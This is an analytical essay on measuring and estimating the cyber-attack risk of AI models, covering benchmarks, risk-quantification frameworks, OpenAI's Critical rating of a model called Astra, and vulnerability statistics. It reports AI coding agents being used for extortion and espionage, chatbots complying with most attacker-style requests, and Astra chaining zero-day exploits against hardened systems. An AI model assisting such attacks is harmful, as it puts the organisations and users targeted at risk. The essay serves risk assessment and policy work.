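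A test can also measure the wrong thing. Researchers have measured how convincing model-written phishing emails are, but *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) cites an older argument that scammers make their emails unconvincing on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Defenders of the tests can answer that a model needn't help with every stage of an attack to increase risk. If finding the flaw used to be the hard part, a model that finds flaws removes the main obstacle.

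A score can understate what a model can do, because criminals may build a better scaffold than the testers did or spend more. Cheating and contamination make scores too high. A genuine success proves that the model can do the task, so an underestimate doesn't weaken the argument that a model is capable. It does undermine a developer's argument that low scores are evidence that a model is safe.

There is direct evidence that attackers can get and use capable models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

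These cases don't show how many other attackers will do the same. Language models made phishing emails easy to write from late 2022, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023. A separate industry count of phishing dropped suddenly that year after a service offering free web domains shut down. Perhaps phishing had been limited by the supply of domains rather than of well-written emails. But the figures could also reflect scammers' slow adoption of language models, and they predate agents that can carry out much of an attack themselves.

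The premise about defenders is the hardest to assess. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a patch protects only the users who install it. But defenders can run the same models on their own code first. This helps organisations with staff to act on the results, but a small public library that never updates its website's software stays exposed. Whether models help attackers or defenders more probably depends on the kind of target.

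Even if all the premises are true, they show only that harm will rise, not whether it will rise by 1% or tenfold.

### Ability without adoption

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that evaluators have mistaken one part of risk for the whole. Risk analysts ask what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how bad it would be. A benchmark helps with the first question and part of the second. To estimate how often attackers would use an ability, the researchers also ask whether it cuts costs, lets attackers reach more targets, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. To estimate the damage, they ask who would use it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in new attackers.

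Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied these questions to chatbots that answer attackers' technical questions. They wrote 100 narrow requests of the kind an attacker might make, most of them phrased innocently. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90–99% of the requests and answered 33–55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate, because the help sped up known techniques and still required some expertise to use. A developer could easily have presented the same figures as alarming.

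"Moderate" is their own judgement, not based on any figure, and it applied only to chatbots. They noted that agents often took "immense skill" to build and that attackers might adopt them more widely if they became easier to build. The extortionist in Anthropic's report was using a coding agent the same year.

That supports an objection they discuss themselves, which is that testers should track many abilities as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which will become dangerous. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. As a caution, they cite more than 7,700 academic works on altering images to fool recognition software, although they knew of no documented case in which an attacker had used the main technique to cause harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera tend to wear a mask instead. This is a good reason to be selective about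 which defences to build, but a weaker reason to stop running broad tests, which take far fewer resources.

### Which parts of an attack get cheaper

Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked where in an attack a model reduces the time, skill or money the attacker needs. They analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident data, and chose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They then used incident records and expert estimates to find each type's bottlenecks, the stages that demand the most of these resources, and selected tests of those stages.

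To see why bottlenecks matter, suppose a criminal would have to spend $10,000 to break into the lending library's network: $500 on phishing emails, $6,000 on finding a usable flaw and $3,500 on everything else. A model that makes the emails 90% cheaper saves $450, while one that makes finding the flaw 90% cheaper saves $5,400 and brings the total down to $4,600. If the stolen data would sell for $5,000, only the second model makes the attack profitable. Gradual improvement in a model can therefore cause a sudden increase in attacks when the cost of an attack falls below what the attacker can earn from it.

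The researchers tried their framework on Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 unpublished challenges from the firm now called Irregular. The model solved 11 of them, including only one of the 12 hard ones. That total is out of date now that much stronger models exist. Gemini succeeded at 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection and attribution, but only 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Astra showed the reverse pattern on Irregular's narrow tasks, with a perfect score on exploitation and a much lower one on evasion. If the two sets of tasks are comparable, the bottleneck has moved from exploiting vulnerabilities to avoiding detection.

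The framework's weak point is the step from success rates to costs. A 40% success rate isn't enough to work out how much cheaper an attack stage becomes, because that also depends on what the attacker would have paid for the same work without the model. Rodriguez and colleagues propose a "cost differential score", but their published results show potential savings as shading on a chart, without dollar amounts.

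### From two benchmark scores to a dollar figure

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do produce dollar amounts. They model nine kinds of attack with the formula

expected yearly loss = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

One of their models covers ransomware gangs of about ten people who attack businesses with 75–250 employees. For a world without useful AI, the researchers assume 10 gangs, 200 attacks per gang each year, a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds and a loss of about $0.8 million per success. Losses then total about $102 million a year. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every step does, so the 6.4% is the product of nine probabilities, such as a 60% chance of getting in and a 65% chance of moving to other machines. Surveys and incident reports informed these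 numbers, but attackers rarely publish their failures, so many of the percentages are educated guesses.

The table shows how the estimate gets from test scores to yearly loss. Multiplying the researchers' most likely values for the individual factors gives the 11% and the $258 million.

| Quantity | Without AI | With the AI of 2025 | Basis for the figure with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench result | – | 55% of 37 puzzles | Measurement |
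| BountyBench result | – | 5 flaws found (12.5%) | Measurement |
| Hardest tasks the AI can do | – | A 43-minute puzzle; the 14th-easiest of 47 BountyBench tasks | Conversion rules |
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | Judgement |
| Attacks per gang each year | 200 | 215 | Judgement |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | Mostly judgement |
| Loss per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | Judgement |
| Yearly loss | $102 million | $258 million | Multiplication |

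The researchers began relying on judgement when they converted a model's score into the hardest task it could solve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 Cybench puzzles, and the researchers assumed these were the 20 that human teams had solved fastest. They then rounded down to the nearest puzzle on a short reference list. For BountyBench, they used a difficulty ranking produced mainly by language models. An agent running o3 had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers credited the agent with the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

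The next inference, from the tasks a model can solve to how well a gang using it would do, is much larger. No data connect the two, so the researchers asked experts to estimate each factor for gangs whose AI could do a given task and all easier ones. The table's figures come from five simulated experts, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same model therefore produced both the Cybench score and the estimates of what that score implies, although a human expert reviewed its answers for implausible values. Some of the assumed links are also weak. For example, the Cybench result helps set the size of the ransom, which the researchers doubt has much to do with either benchmark.

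Nine human experts also made estimates for this kind of attack. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of completing each step were within 6% of the humans' on average. But the humans expected larger increases in quantities such as the number of gangs, and their answers could imply an increase in total losses more than ten times as large. Some of the humans thought AI would bring in new gangs, while others argued that the main barrier to joining the ransomware business isn't technical. One ransomware operation, for example, had required new partners to pay a deposit of one bitcoin.

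The final step also involves choosing which totals to compare. The $258 million with AI is fairer to compare with the $102 million without it, because both multiply single best guesses. The researchers also ran a simulation that drew each factor from a range of values, and its most likely total with AI was $103 million. That figure is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, in which 90% of the results lie between $9 million and $1.75 billion, so comparing it with the $102 million could misleadingly suggest that AI had made no difference.

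The simulation even showed AI reducing expected losses from espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' reasoning that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, and cutting off the extreme outcomes lowers the average.

The study assumes two of the argument's premises, that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond. According to the figures in the table, defenders would cancel the entire increase if they cut the chance of the initial break-in from 66% to 26%. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the study's exact amounts. The calculation is more useful for finding the specific number on which two experts disagree, which is hard when both simply call a risk "high".

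### Updating an estimate

Estimates like these need revising as new evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, diagrams that give each uncertain fact a probability and link it to the facts that affect it. Murray and colleagues built their models as simple Bayesian networks.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into well-protected networks. A model with this ability would pass a certain test 80% of the time, and a model without it would pass 10% of the time. If the new model passes, the chance that it has the ability becomes

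0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%

Suppose also that the chance of a serious attack next year is 30% if the model has the ability and 5% if it doesn't. The pass then raises the estimated chance of an attack from 10% to about 22%. If the test's answers may have leaked, so that a model without the ability would pass 40% of the time, the same pass raises it to only about 13%. Doubts about a test therefore change the estimate itself rather than just adding a caveat.

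People still have to estimate the probabilities, and there is no record of past AI-enabled disasters to check those estimates against. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data are scarce, that experts often disagree, and that researchers would have to keep revising the network as attackers change their methods. The calculation also can't determine how much risk is acceptable, which they consider a question for society.

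### OpenAI's Critical finding

Most developers decide how to handle a model by using capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for stronger precautions, rather than by calculating risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that such abilities are easier to measure than risk, but lists how to translate test performance into risk among the open questions. Jackson and colleagues object that many thresholds depend on vague words such as "meaningful" and don't specify a baseline for comparison. The company Magic has a more precise threshold, which includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days.

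A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, if it has either of two abilities. The first is finding zero-days and writing working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company couldn't rule out that Astra met this threshold. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet satisfy stricter security rules. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

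Benchmark scores contributed to the decision, but the expert-led tests match the threshold's wording more closely. Astra combined zero-days in a hardened browser into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also used several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control of the machine.

Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. Both findings can be true. Neither company names its targets or defines "hardened", so Irregular's toughest products may have been harder to attack than OpenAI's targets. OpenAI also had Astra rework its browser exploit after a first success, while the budget and set-up for each FrontierCyber challenge are fixed in advance. Astra's failures on the seven Elite challenges are too few to establish a firm limit on its abilities.

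The results support the claim that Astra can defeat some hardened systems, but the threshold requires "many", and OpenAI described expert-led successes against only two. OpenAI also wrote in its summary that Astra works "without a person guiding each step", which is a lower bar than the threshold's "without human intervention". The published evidence falls somewhat short of the threshold's wording, although OpenAI may have more that it hasn't released.

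The decision is easier to defend as a precaution. Wrongly calling Astra Critical would mainly cause delay and inconvenience to legitimate users, while wrongly deciding it wasn't Critical could lead to serious attacks. Irregular also concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

The Critical label describes what Astra can do, not how much harm will follow. OpenAI accepted that its tests showed a dangerous ability, then used safeguards to try to keep attackers from getting it. It released the model after judging that these safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

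### Evidence from real attacks

If the whole argument is right, more capable models should eventually lead to more harm outside the laboratory. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported in November that the number of software vulnerabilities recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than double the 2025 total. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

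A steady share of a much larger total means more exploited flaws. If 1.4% applies to both years, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026 and fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025, so the number at least doubled.

The damage did not necessarily double too, because attackers can use one flaw against thousands of companies or fifty flaws against a few. That may be why Martin reported in September that nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches. Attackers may also have known about some of the newly recorded flaws for years. When a model helps a defender discover one of those, the count of exploited flaws rises even though users become safer.

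The 1.4% could still rise, because attackers have had little time to exploit flaws recorded in October or November. VulnCheck's explanation of the surge is about how people are finding flaws. It doesn't show how many of the exploited flaws attackers found or used with a model's help.
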